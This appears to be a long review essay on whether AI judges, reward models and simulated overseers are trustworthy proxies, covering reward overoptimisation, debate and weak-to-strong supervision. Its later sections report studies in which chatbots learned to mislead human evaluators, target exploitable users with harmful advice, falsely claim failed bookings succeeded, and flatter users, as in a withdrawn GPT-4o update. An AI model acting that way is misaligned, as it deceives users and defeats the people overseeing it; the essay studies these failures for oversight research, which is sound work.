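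In an invented example, past changes altered the judge's score by 0.5 points on average and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. The trial-level R² is 0.6, which is better than the later colorectal cancer figure of 0.46 but worse than the 0.85 for early breast cancer. If a new change alters the score by x points, the expected effect on customers is

expected effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

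with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around it. A rise of 2.94 points in the score therefore predicts a gain of 0.28 points in problems solved, just enough to bring the risk down to 10%. The company would ship anything above 2.94, kill anything below −3.02 and test the rest.

| Trial-level R² | Score gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
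| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an excellent judge, more than half of the changes would still need to be tested on people, because most changes have small effects and the direction of a small effect is hard to predict.

The R² calculated from the log can be too low or too high. Random error in the judge's scores and the A/B tests lowers it, so in this example a true R² of 0.6 would be measured as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error from the variation in the log. Mixing different kinds of change can raise the R². Suppose that rewritten prompts tend to lower both the score and user outcomes, and new models tend to raise both, but the score doesn't predict outcomes within either group. The R² for the two groups combined could still be 0.81, even though the score wouldn't help the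 company choose between two prompts.

The rule also depends on the next change being like past ones and on effects being normally distributed. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome. The rule then shipped changes that didn't help users 26% of the time, against a promised maximum of 10%. A company that ships without testing would not see these failures, so Schultzberg recommends random audits.

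### Clear headlines and clicks

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that ran thousands of randomised headline tests. The analysis covered 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of people who clicked.

The R² was 0.023 after correction for measurement error. Noise can't explain the weak relationship, because random error would have lowered the R² by only about a third. A new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one to ship without an A/B test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change was tested.

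But the judge was told to favour headlines that didn't hold back the point to force a click, not to predict clicks. Holding back the point is a well-known way of getting clicks, so a judge asked which headline people would click might have done much better. The result shows that the rule can keep us from relying on an uninformative score, as intended. It is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, although companies often measure clarity or helpfulness and hope that engagement will follow.

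Even a judge designed to predict A/B tests can look better than it is. According to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), the new page won in most of the tests in published collections of web-page tests. A judge that always picks the new page is therefore right about 75–85% of the time, but its picks don't help anyone choose between pages. The same project tested LLM judges against real A/B results for six weeks, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Most results were negative, and the one promising setting was inconclusive on new data.

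### Would a prediction of no effect have done as well?

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, apply a similar check to simulated experiments. Researchers often say that a simulation matches a human result if the two effects differ by less than some margin. More exactly, the 90% interval for the difference has to lie within the margin. Shao and colleagues ask how often someone would pass this test by always predicting that the treatment does nothing. That prediction passes whenever

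size of human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin

so researchers can work out the answer before they run any simulation.

They applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues had collected. They used the 156 effects about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis, and the margin was 0.20 standard deviations of people's answers.

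| | No-effect prediction passes | No-effect prediction fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

GPT-4 matched 58 of the human results, but this is poor evidence that it was responding to the treatments, because predicting no effect every time would have matched 72. However, 16 of GPT-4's matches were effects. A simulation that ignored the treatments, but had as much random noise as GPT-4's predictions, would have matched only 1.58 effects on average, so GPT-4 was clearly responding to the treatments.

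GPT-4 lost so many matches mainly because it exaggerated effects. Its average squared error was only 10% lower than if it had always predicted no effect. When Shao and colleagues scaled its predictions down, using the other experiments to decide by how much, the error was 66% lower and the number of matches rose to 76. They planned their analysis of the archive only after seeing the results of another part of their project, but GPT-4 beat the chance figure by a wide margin in every variant they tried.

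In that other part, which they preregistered, they simulated two experiments on climate attitudes with Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model. One experiment told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. The researchers gave the model each respondent's earlier answers and had it respond both with and without the message. The message barely changed the intentions of the real respondents (0.007 standard deviations) or the simulated ones (0.028). This counted as a match under the registered criterion, but a prediction of no effect would also have passed, and two smaller models passed even though their simulated respondents moved slightly in the wrong direction.

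The message did change what people believed about other Americans, by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet's simulated respondents changed by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. As with the real people, those who had most underestimated public support changed their beliefs the most. A campaign might have done reasonably well using Sonnet to choose whom to inform, but it would have been badly misled about whether informing people was worthwhile. The researchers singled out the comparison of beliefs only after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated.

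### How many people a comparison needs

A human experiment can be too small to confirm even a perfect simulation. The 90% interval for the difference always includes the uncertainty in the human result, so no independent simulation can pass unless 1.645 times the human standard error is below the margin. For an experiment with two equal groups of n people, the standard error is about √(2/n) standard deviations, which gives

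n > 2 × (1.645 / margin)²

This means about 136 people per group for a margin of 0.20 and 540 for a margin of 0.10. At these minimum sizes, a simulation would pass only if it matched the human estimate almost exactly. For a perfect simulation to have an 80% chance of passing, the experiment would need about 430 people per group at a margin of 0.20 and 1,710 at 0.10. In the 70-experiment archive, 63% of the effects were estimated too imprecisely for any simulation to pass at a margin of 0.10.

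Experiments on groups are harder still, because each discussion counts as one observation. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which five people had to pool facts that only some of them knew. In the human experiment, which had 70 groups in each condition, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9 out of 30. No simulation could have passed with a margin below 1.33 facts, nearly half that effect. Sonnet's simulated groups mentioned 27.24 facts on average without a facilitator, so a facilitator could have added at most 2.76.

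Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate every member of groups making foreign-policy decisions, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. Like people, the simulated groups took more risks when a choice was described in terms of losses. The simulation got five of six directions right, but coin flips would do at least as well 11% of the time. In comparisons between kinds of people, it was right in 91 of 108 cases, fewer than the 102 it would have got right by predicting "no difference" every time.

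### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

AI developers face the same problem when they choose a reward model for training. They usually compare accuracy, the share of test questions on which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer labelled as better. Accuracy is output-level evidence, but developers need to know how good a chatbot will be after training on the reward model's scores.

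Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the truth and measured how well chatbots did when optimised for the other nine. A reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the chatbot's result when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it guided reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. No people were involved, since the truth was always another reward model.

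*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between the two uses. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance on other tests when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, accuracy helped to identify the worst ones, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the most accurate gave poor results because they had been built from a different base model than the chatbot. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

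An accurate judge can also fail because it gives nearly every answer the same score. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to one question and reinforce the better ones. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters did well on a fixed test but gave almost identical scores to all four answers in each group that the researchers examined, so the chatbot had little to learn from. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters spread its scores more widely and produced a chatbot that GPT-4o rated higher. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise found that the most accurate judge need not be the best for training.

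Accuracy still has some value. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls an earlier version of RewardBench a useful proxy overall, though a higher score did not always mean a better chatbot. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the trained chatbot's quality than other benchmarks' scores do. A test that resembles the intended use should better predict performance in that use.

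The most striking failure is in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B scored 74.7%. Both judges gave steadily higher scores as training went on. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

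Lai and colleagues think that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for the wrong reason. In their illustration, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A chatbot trained by such a judge may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check the judges' explanations and found faulty reasons behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the judges they used to train chatbots, the quality of the resulting chatbot had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy, depending on the benchmark, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason.

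Most of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six judges, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for being right for the right reason. Six closely related judges are too few to say which measure is better. A developer who picked the most accurate of the six on HelpSteer3 would have got the best chatbot, but could not have spotted the problem with RRM-32B from its accuracy.

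## Does the proxy survive being trained against?

Unlike a drug, which can't change its own chemistry to suppress more extra heartbeats, a chatbot in training changes in response to its scores. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the chatbot may write one by chance, get a high score and then write more of them. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the chatbot has no information about the judge beyond the scores.

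When drug companies screen thousands of compounds, they also select for test results that overstate how well a compound works, which is why Scannell and Bosley's model predicts that the chosen compounds will do worse in patients than in tests. But a company picks from a fixed set of compounds, while training repeats the selection thousands of times, with each round starting from the results of the last. A judge can therefore be accurate about a chatbot's answers before training and badly wrong about them afterwards.

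### Ordinary errors and rare, large ones

The simplest model of a judge is

score = true value + error

Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, as in the drug-screening model, and the error has three times the variance of the true value. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.5. A higher score means a better answer on average, however hard the developer selects.

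Rare, large errors have a very different effect. Suppose a second judge is perfect on 999 answers in 1,000, but the remaining one contains something that confuses it and adds between 10 and 1,000 points to the score. These confusing answers are of average quality. A developer who generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the best answer if none of them confuses the judge, and an average one otherwise:

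expected true value = 0.999^N × expected highest true value among N

The table gives the winner's true value in standard deviations above the average answer.

| Answers generated | Judge with ordinary errors | Judge with rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | about 0 |

In a test on random pairs of answers, the first judge would pick the better answer 67% of the time and the second 99.9%. The second judge is much better for light selection but useless for heavy selection, and an ordinary accuracy test would rarely reveal this.

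Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely differing from the starting model and being no more useful. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can't rule this out. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, however, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

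Kwa and colleagues then examined two small reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for text that one of the models would score too highly, and found only modest gains in score, from text that a chatbot would almost never write. This is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, so even light tails don't guarantee a good result.

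### How far has training moved the model?

To compare light and heavy training, researchers need a measure of how much the chatbot has changed. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log [P(answer) after training / P(answer) before training]

The average is over the trained chatbot's answers. If it gives only half the answers it used to give, each twice as often, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

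Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to plot how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised chatbots against those and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results:

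best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, then falls while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

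Larger reward models had a smaller β, so chatbots could train against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Ordinary, independent errors can't explain a falling gold score, because with such errors a higher score from the reward model always means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the chatbot's shift away from the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. This shift would also explain why *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that the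 most informative accuracy tests for reinforcement learning compared excellent answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, which changes the answers less, tests comparing middling answers with poor ones were more informative.

Some newer methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but they can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

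### Have larger judges and more data solved the problem?

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a ceiling on the possible gain. Let σ be the standard deviation of answer quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Then

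gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the quality of the others. Even with perfect labels, picking the best of 2M answers yields a gain of at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to each question. The second term is then log 201, or 5.3, so moving the chatbot further than a KL divergence of 5.3 can't raise the ceiling. Picking the best of 550 answers moves it about that far.

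Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the best gain at each size. The gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. Under that rule, the 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, growth in line with log M fitted almost as well. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot, so they tested the limits of selection more directly than the behaviour of a full training run.

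Recent language models used as judges can fail quickly when a model is trained against them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. Each model was judged by a copy of itself with a grading prompt. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for research plans, stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce.

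Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. When training used the weaker judges' scores instead, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even when training was stopped near the best point, the gain was only 8% of the gain from direct training for stories and 39% for plans.

### When people approve more wrong answers

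All these experiments used a model's judgments as the standard for good answers, so they can't show whether people would notice that the answers had got worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with 45 human evaluators.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model built either from human verdicts on such arguments or from general chatbot preferences. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

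| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

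The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Once the models were trained, evaluators in the first setting did worse than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes for questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less.

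In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind these results and found that the training was far from ordinary, even though the results had become a standard example of ordinary training teaching a model to mislead people. The code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 before the model saw them. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly and gets no reward for trying, so it can only learn to make its answers persuasive.

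Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore have mattered too.

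Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain models in the other two settings. In programming, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such cuts are common in practice. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

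The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about training in which the judge can check the answer. It is more relevant to work that people can't check, because a persuasive mistake and a correct answer can earn the same reward there too. Even a simulated judge that perfectly imitated hurried people would then train a chatbot to persuade them.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A user's thumbs-up is even easier to exploit than a paid rater's rating, because the chatbot can learn something about the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The simulated users talked about their problems, tried to book travel, asked for advice about risky choices or discussed politics.

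The researchers first made every simulated user exploitable. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated good news highly.

They then made only 2% of the users in the conversations about personal problems exploitable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible. An evaluation that averaged over all users could easily miss this, because a chatbot that harmed every exploitable user would still behave well with the other 98%. Standard tests for toxicity and flattery showed no change from the original model.

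Two remedies worked poorly. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

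Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and prompted the exploitable ones to reward harmful answers. We therefore can't learn from the experiment how many real people are like this or how they would respond. It does show that a small, recognisable group can be enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour, so a developer who trains with simulated users has to simulate unusual users accurately as well as average ones.

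### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

Ratings from real users contributed to a similar failure in a released product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's account, published that May, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

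This happened even though the ratings and the A/B tests both came from real people. Both measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The same problem limits the method in the previous section, which predicts A/B results from a judge's score. If the A/B test measures immediate approval, a judge could predict its results perfectly and still help to release a chatbot that is bad for its users. Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence from Wen's experiment, accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

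### Updating the judge during training

One remedy is to stop before the judge's errors do much damage, get new expert judgments on the chatbot's latest answers, update the judge and continue. Gao's curve gives a rough idea of the benefit. If a developer divides training into k equal rounds and updates the reward model before each, the predicted gold score is

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

At the distance d where a single round would peak, its score is β × d. Using k rounds to cover that distance multiplies the score by 1 + log k, so four rounds would yield about 2.4 times the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which can't hold for very large k. New data also won't remove the ordinary errors that reduce α.

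Ye and Benton tested this remedy in 2026 on their stories and research plans. In one version, they rewrote the judge's grading instructions after each round, using the expert's comments. Every 50 training steps, they checked about 100 new expert scores and stopped training if the scores had fallen, because overoptimisation was hard to reverse. In another version, they regularly trained the judge itself on new expert reviews. The table compares both versions with training on the expert's scores alone.

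| Task and judge | Share of the possible gain recovered | Expert judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judge never updated | 8% | only to decide when to stop |
| Stories, rewritten instructions | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| Stories, judge retrained on fewer reviews | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories, judge retrained on more reviews | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Plans, judge never updated | 39% | only to decide when to stop |
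| Plans, rewritten instructions | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Plans, judge retrained on reviews | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the instructions helped with stories in the first round but hardly at all after that, and it didn't help with plans. Retraining the judge worked much better, as long as the expert explained its scores. When the judge learned from the scores alone, the chatbot overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on only the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

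The correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's fell as the chatbot trained, but it was sometimes still positive while the chatbot was getting worse by the expert's standards. A developer therefore can't rely on a positive correlation as a sign that it is safe to continue training.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, so nobody has shown that the same savings are possible with human experts. The 100% means only that the chatbot did as well as one trained on the expert's own scores. When the researchers trained on those scores for too long, the chatbot's answers became too alike, and they had to choose a stopping point by hand. Regular updates can keep a judge close to the expert, but if the expert is easily fooled, the updated judge will be too.

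## Can a simulated overseer make a human overseer's mistakes?

If the people who oversee an AI system are easily fooled, its developer needs to find out before relying on them. Researchers often test this with a language model in the overseer's place. A language model that makes fewer mistakes than human raters is normally welcome, but in this test it would hide the problem the developer is looking for.

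Suppose an AI system gives 100 wrong answers, and people approve 20 of them because the arguments are persuasive. A simulated overseer also approves 20, but mostly different ones, because they are long. The two overseers look equally reliable. The developer then limits the length of answers, and the simulated overseer approves only 5 wrong ones. The limit seems to work, but people may still approve the same 20 answers as before. To be useful here, a simulated overseer has to approve the same wrong answers as people do, not just the same number.

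### Debate with human and simulated judges

Researchers have tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, with both human and simulated judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, which ran on GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story and quote from it, but the judge couldn't read it. A program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, a setup known as consultancy.

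| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The LLM judges ranked the three conditions in the same order as the human judges, and debate improved on no help by 28 points for both. But debate's advantage over a single adviser was 22 points for the LLM judges and 10 for the human judges, so a developer who used LLM judges to decide whether debate was worth the extra trouble would have overestimated its benefit.

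The two kinds of judge also had different weaknesses. LLM judges favoured answers because of their position or length, which the researchers had to correct for. People who chose wrongly after a debate usually did so because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. The 21 human judges weren't typical overseers, because Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people and kept those who agreed most with the others and explained their choices best.

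Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, but used only simulated judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and judges ranged from the same model down to much weaker ones. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. It clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

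That could mean that debate doesn't help much with reasoning, or that these models were bad at judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected the second, because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, and called for studies with human judges.

### Judges built to share people's beliefs

Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither tried to give the simulated judges a particular person's beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) did this with claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, these people judged 70.1% of claims correctly, up from 63.2%. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same people's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge claims while playing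 them.

These simulated people were correct up to 78.5% of the time, which Rahman and colleagues took as a sign that they could supervise advanced AI. They may well be better judges, but they imitate people less accurately than GPT-4o without any persona, which was correct 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people.

The agreement rates support this. On a true-or-false question, two judges who are both wrong must agree, so

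share of claims both get wrong = (agreement + first judge's error rate + second judge's error rate − 100%) / 2

GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people on 67.9% of the claims they debated. If the accuracy figures above apply to those claims, both were wrong on (67.9 + 29.9 + 30.2 − 100) / 2 = 14% of them. GPT-4o repeated about 47% of people's mistakes, compared with the 30% expected by chance. With personas, agreement was 66.1%, and by the same calculation GPT-4o repeated about 30% of people's mistakes, compared with the 22% expected by chance. Giving the model people's beliefs made it more accurate but did not make it repeat more of their mistakes.

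A larger study suggests that simulated judges can even reverse the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) first asked people a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could fly faster than sound. They then asked a more specific one, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Participants answered the specific question again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single adviser. The researchers also put the questions to language models told to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief.

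| Judge | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People with the correct belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| People with the mistaken belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the correct belief | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the mistaken belief | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

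Debate helped mistaken people, but a single adviser didn't. When Claude played mistaken people, the single adviser helped and debate didn't. The human groups in the table had only 32 to 48 members each, and no single group's change is statistically significant. Across all 92 people who read a debate, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is significant.

The result also depended on which model played the judge. When told to hold the mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. A developer with no human data wouldn't know which result to trust. The instructions may partly explain these results. The models had to answer from the assigned point of view but also revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that changed its answer might have been following the second instruction rather than doing what a mistaken person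 would do.

Simulated judges can also be harsher than people. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points less than people did. A test that uses such a judge might underestimate how readily people accept a poor argument.

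### Can a model act as if it knew less?

The table from Carro and colleagues also shows how hard it is to simulate partial knowledge. People who knew a general fact, such as that supersonic aircraft existed, still got nearly 40% of the specific questions wrong. Claude, given the same general belief, got only 9% wrong, because it apparently knew most of the details too.

Work on role-play has found similar problems. In one test from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden. The model playing the character understands the sentence but has to answer as someone who doesn't. In most of their replies, eleven models with downloadable weights used information that their characters couldn't have, although most of these models could say what the character had perceived.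 Most of the six proprietary models held the information back, so better models may solve this part of the problem.

However, models can withhold information more easily than they can reason badly in the way people do. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared real learners' spoken reasoning with that of models told to reason as beginners. The models were wordier and more coherent, and moved more directly towards a solution. Giving them more context increased the mismatch, because they resolved ambiguities that beginners usually leave unresolved.

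According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. The researchers are exploring a remedy in which a second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and the simulated person uses that fact only that often. This could correct how often the simulated person is wrong, but an overseer's mistakes also depend on which arguments they find convincing.

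### A small model as the human supervisor

A smaller model doesn't have to pretend to know less. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models in place of people to supervise larger ones. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the large model with one trained on correct labels:

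share of gap recovered = (result with weak labels − small model's result) / (result with correct labels − small model's result)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one 72% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the share of the gap closed is 12/20, or 60%. On language tasks, a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 could bring GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 when an added training technique reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. Much less of the gap closed when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

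Burns and colleagues listed two main ways the analogy fails. First, a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it could learn to copy its supervisors' errors even when it could answer correctly. A small model's errors may be harder to copy and different in kind. Second, GPT-4's training text already included examples of people doing these tasks well. The weak labels only had to bring out abilities that people had demonstrated many times, whereas no such demonstrations exist for tasks beyond human ability. Both differences probably make the experiment's results more encouraging than they would be with people supervising a future model.

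### Errors that the judge shares with the model

A simulated overseer used to test how well people would oversee a model needs to make the mistakes people would make. One that permanently replaces people doesn't need to make those mistakes, but it must notice the mistakes of the model it oversees.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise the figure even for unrelated models. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike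 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and concluded that harder questions explained little of it.

Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones.

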